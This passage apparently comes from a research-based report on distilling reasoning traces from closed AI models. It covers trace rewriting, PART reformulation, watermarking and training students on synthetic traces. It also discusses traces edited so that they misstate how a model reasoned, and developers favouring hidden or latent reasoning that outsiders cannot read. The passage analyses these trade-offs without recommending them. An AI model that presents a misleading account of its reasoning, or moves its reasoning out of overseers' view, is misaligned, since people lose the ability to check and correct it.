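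In August 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended distillation in an essay arguing for open AI models. La Nación's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* quotes his principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". He thinks the United States cannot lead in AI if it restricts distillation by its own developers. Meta has an interest in this argument because it releases open models and has struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

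Zuckerberg's principle is easier to apply to published answers than to hidden traces. Customers observe answers when using a service, but a provider that returns only a summary of the trace has chosen not to let them observe the full version. If everyone accepted the principle, companies would have a stronger reason to hide their traces, because secrecy would be their main protection.

Other critics point to a double standard. Fortune (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI want aggressive enforcement against foreign companies that copy their systems, while defending their own large-scale collection of other people's work as fair use. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations against Chinese companies and argued that distillation is widespread in both China and the United States (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET).

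LawAI, a legal research organisation, argues that "theft" is an inaccurate word for distilling a closed model, because the distiller does not break in to download the model's parameters or source code, and copyright does not protect what they take. This doesn't make every method of obtaining the text acceptable. Distillation often breaks the provider's terms of use, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, and a campaign to extract hidden reasoning raises questions that training on ordinary answers does not.

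### Can a trace stay readable but teach less?

Developers could also alter the traces they show instead of hiding them. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, set two conditions for a successful defence:

$$\text{Acc}(S_{\text{clean}}) - \text{Acc}(S_{\text{rewritten}}) > \delta, \qquad \text{Acc}(T) - \text{Acc}(T_{\text{rewritten}}) \le \epsilon$$

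$S_{\text{clean}}$ is a student trained on the original traces, $S_{\text{rewritten}}$ is one trained on the altered traces, and $T$ is the teacher. The student's accuracy must fall by more than a large margin $\delta$, while the accuracy of the answers users receive may fall by at most a small margin $\epsilon$.

The most effective version used one language model to rewrite the traces and another to improve the rewriting instructions. The second model proposed instructions, and the researchers measured how much accuracy a few test student models lost after training on the rewritten traces. The second model then used those scores to propose better instructions. The rewritten traces had to remain coherent and keep the right answer.

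The teacher was DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled model, and the students had between 1 and 3 billion parameters. The students' accuracy on GSM8K and MATH fell below 20%, up to 61% lower than with training on the original traces. The accuracy of the teacher's responses rose by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH, because the rewriting model corrected some of the mistakes in them.

The teacher's improvement is unlikely to carry over to a leading commercial model. The model that did the rewriting, gpt-oss-120B, was much larger than the teacher and could fix errors that the teacher could not. A company protecting its best model may have no stronger model to do the rewriting. Ma and colleagues also tested only supervised fine-tuning. But someone copying the model could not easily repair the text, since paraphrasing the rewritten traces before training made the students do even worse.

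Ding and colleagues tested a gentler method, called PART, and asked people about the result. It removes remarks such as "Hmm" and "Wait", then moves each intermediate conclusion in front of the reasoning that supports it. An invented trace for 47 + 38 shows the effect:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Hmm, 7 + 8 = 15, so write 5 and carry 1. Now the tens: 4 + 3 + 1 = 8. That gives 85. |
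| Reformulated | The sum is 85. 7 + 8 = 15, so write 5 and carry 1. The tens are 4 + 3 + 1 = 8. |

A person can read either version, and many mathematics books state a result before proving it. The change is more serious for a student model. Because the model generates text from left to right, the reformulated example trains it to write "85" before the sums that would help it find 85.

The case for removing "Hmm" and "Wait" comes from the way SFT adjusts a model. If the model assigns probabilities $p_i$ to the possible next tokens, and $y$ is the token that actually comes next, the squared size of the gradient at the model's output is

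$$\sum_i p_i^2 + 1 - 2p_y$$

Suppose there are only two possible tokens. If the model gives the right one a probability of 0.9, the formula gives 0.02. At a probability of 0.1, it gives 1.62, which is 81 times as large. Words like "Wait" are hard for student models to predict, so they have an outsized influence on training. Ding and colleagues infer that removing them disrupts learning, while a reader loses almost nothing.

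They had GPT-4o reformulate a public set of about 17,000 traces and fine-tuned students on either version. The last row comes from a larger set of 114,000 traces, which a small model with 1.5 billion parameters reformulated. Scores are in percent, and the average covers tests of mathematics, code and science:

| Student | AIME 2024, original | AIME 2024, reformulated | Average, original | Average, reformulated |
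|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.0 | 8.8 | 32.4 | 25.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 32.7 | 22.1 | 49.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 43.8 | 25.8 | 60.8 | 49.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 54.2 | 46.9 | 69.8 | 63.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, larger set | 46.7 | 28.5 | 56.1 | 43.6 |

Every student lost between 6 and 13 points on average. More data did not make up for the change, since the 7-billion-parameter student learned less from 114,000 reformulated traces than from 17,000 originals. A bigger student could, however, since the 32-billion-parameter model scored higher after training on reformulated traces than the 14-billion-parameter model did after training on originals.

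Readers lost much less. Ding and colleagues collected 31 questionnaires. Most respondents judged the reformulated traces about as informative as the originals and clearly preferred them to summaries. Software that searched for close matches found 91% of the original text in the reformulated traces, compared with 18% in the summaries. The questionnaire measured how informative the text seemed, which is not quite the same as how well people understood it.

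These results weaken the idea that a trace is useful for training because people can read it. PART kept the information that readers valued but made the text worse for training student models. This agrees with the earlier finding that shuffling a trace's steps harms training far more than putting wrong numbers in it. A student model needs the steps in an order it can reproduce, while a reader can check the reasoning after seeing the conclusion.

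A copier may be able to undo some of the damage with RL. In an earlier experiment, RL largely made up for moderate damage to traces but not for heavy damage. PART's smaller losses may therefore be easier to recover from than those caused by Ma and colleagues' rewriting, although neither group tested this.

Altered traces also mislead users slightly. A trace that begins with its conclusion doesn't show the order in which the model worked, so someone trying to find where the model went wrong may be reading an edited account. A developer could keep the original for its own debugging and training, but outsiders would see only the edited version.

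Watermarking avoids some of these drawbacks because it aims to identify a copier instead of making the text less useful. Ma and colleagues inserted an unusual association into 10% of the traces and tested whether students had picked it up. With 20 test questions per attempt, they detected it in at least 99% of attempts for all three students, with a false alarm rate of no more than 2%. If this works at a larger scale, a company could publish useful traces and have better evidence in a dispute like the one over K3.

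### What did students gain from synthetic traces?

Hiding or altering a trace offers less protection if a rival can make an adequate substitute. Zhang and colleagues trained students on synthetic traces, which another model had written to fit GPT-5.4 mini's visible answers and summaries. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 10,000 examples. The table gives their scores in percent:

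| Training | MATH-500, Qwen | MATH-500, Llama | JEEBench, Qwen | JEEBench, Llama | LiveCodeBench, Qwen | LiveCodeBench, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 42.1 | 28.3 | 16.6 | 28.9 | 13.1 |
| Answers alone | 68.4 | 13.0 | 27.6 | 6.3 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Summaries and answers | 19.8 | 16.4 | 1.6 | 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Synthetic traces | 76.0 | 52.4 | 43.7 | 19.9 | 28.9 | 10.0 |
| R1's published traces | 72.2 | 59.6 | 43.7 | 23.8 | 33.2 | 9.8 |

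After training on synthetic traces, both students improved on mathematics and on the Indian entrance exam questions in JEEBench. Qwen's score on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench stayed the same and Llama's fell by 3 points, perhaps because the synthetic reasoning resembled mathematical working more than programming.

Training directly on OpenAI's summaries did far more harm than good. Summaries worked better in OpenAI's own study, where they came with records of tool use, so their value may depend heavily on what accompanies them.

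R1's published traces matched or beat the synthetic ones in four of the six comparisons. GPT-5.4 mini, whose traces are hidden, was about as good as R1 on these tests, so a rival had little to gain from imitating it. Zhang and colleagues expect synthetic traces to be more valuable when the model with hidden traces is much stronger than any open model. If they are right, hiding traces protects only the part of a company's lead that rivals can't already close by training on published traces.

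Zhang and colleagues also used R1 as the teacher, because they could compare synthetic traces with its real ones. When a much weaker model helped produce the synthetic traces, Qwen scored 71.8% on MATH-500, compared with 72.2% with the real traces. The gap was wider on JEEBench, at 36.3% compared with 43.7%. In a few cases, synthetic traces made with the help of a more capable model beat the real ones by a few points, possibly because they left out R1's dead ends.

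These students were small, and the synthetic traces may have taught them some reasoning from the model that wrote the traces as well as from GPT-5.4 mini. But synthetic traces can be useful without matching the hidden reasoning. Hiding the reasoning therefore gives a company only limited protection, because the good answers its customers see already provide some training material.

### Which way do the incentives point?

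Developers who reuse reasoning traces internally have a reason to keep them readable. Hiding the traces from customers doesn't change that, but it means user experience is no longer a strong reason to keep them clear. DeepSeek said it edited its traces mainly for the product, because users were going to read them. If customers see only a summary, a developer can have a model write a tidy one from an untidy trace. The developer may then tolerate reasoning that it would have cleaned up for publication, and outsiders would find it hard to notice. Hidden traces may still be legible in most cases.

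Fear of copying gives developers a clear reason to hide traces, but much less reason to make them illegible, because a rival who obtains garbled tokens can still train on them. Latent reasoning would offer stronger protection, since one model's vectors are of little direct use to a model with a different design. A company worried about rivals might therefore prefer latent reasoning even if it worked no better than reasoning in text.

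That last step is conjecture. In the 2026 disputes, OpenAI and Anthropic have called for better detection, tighter access and enforcement, but neither appears to have proposed opaque reasoning as a defence against copying. GPT-6 Astra's recurrent depth moves some reasoning out of the text, but it reportedly appeals because it is efficient.

The risk of copying alone probably would not persuade a developer to give up written reasoning. Hiding a trace is much easier than training a model to reason in another way, and reasoning in vectors would not stop rivals from learning from the model's answers. If latent reasoning becomes more capable or cheaper to run, protection from copying could be another reason to adopt it. A developer that releases open weights has less to gain from this protection, because it already lets others run its model and collect the output.
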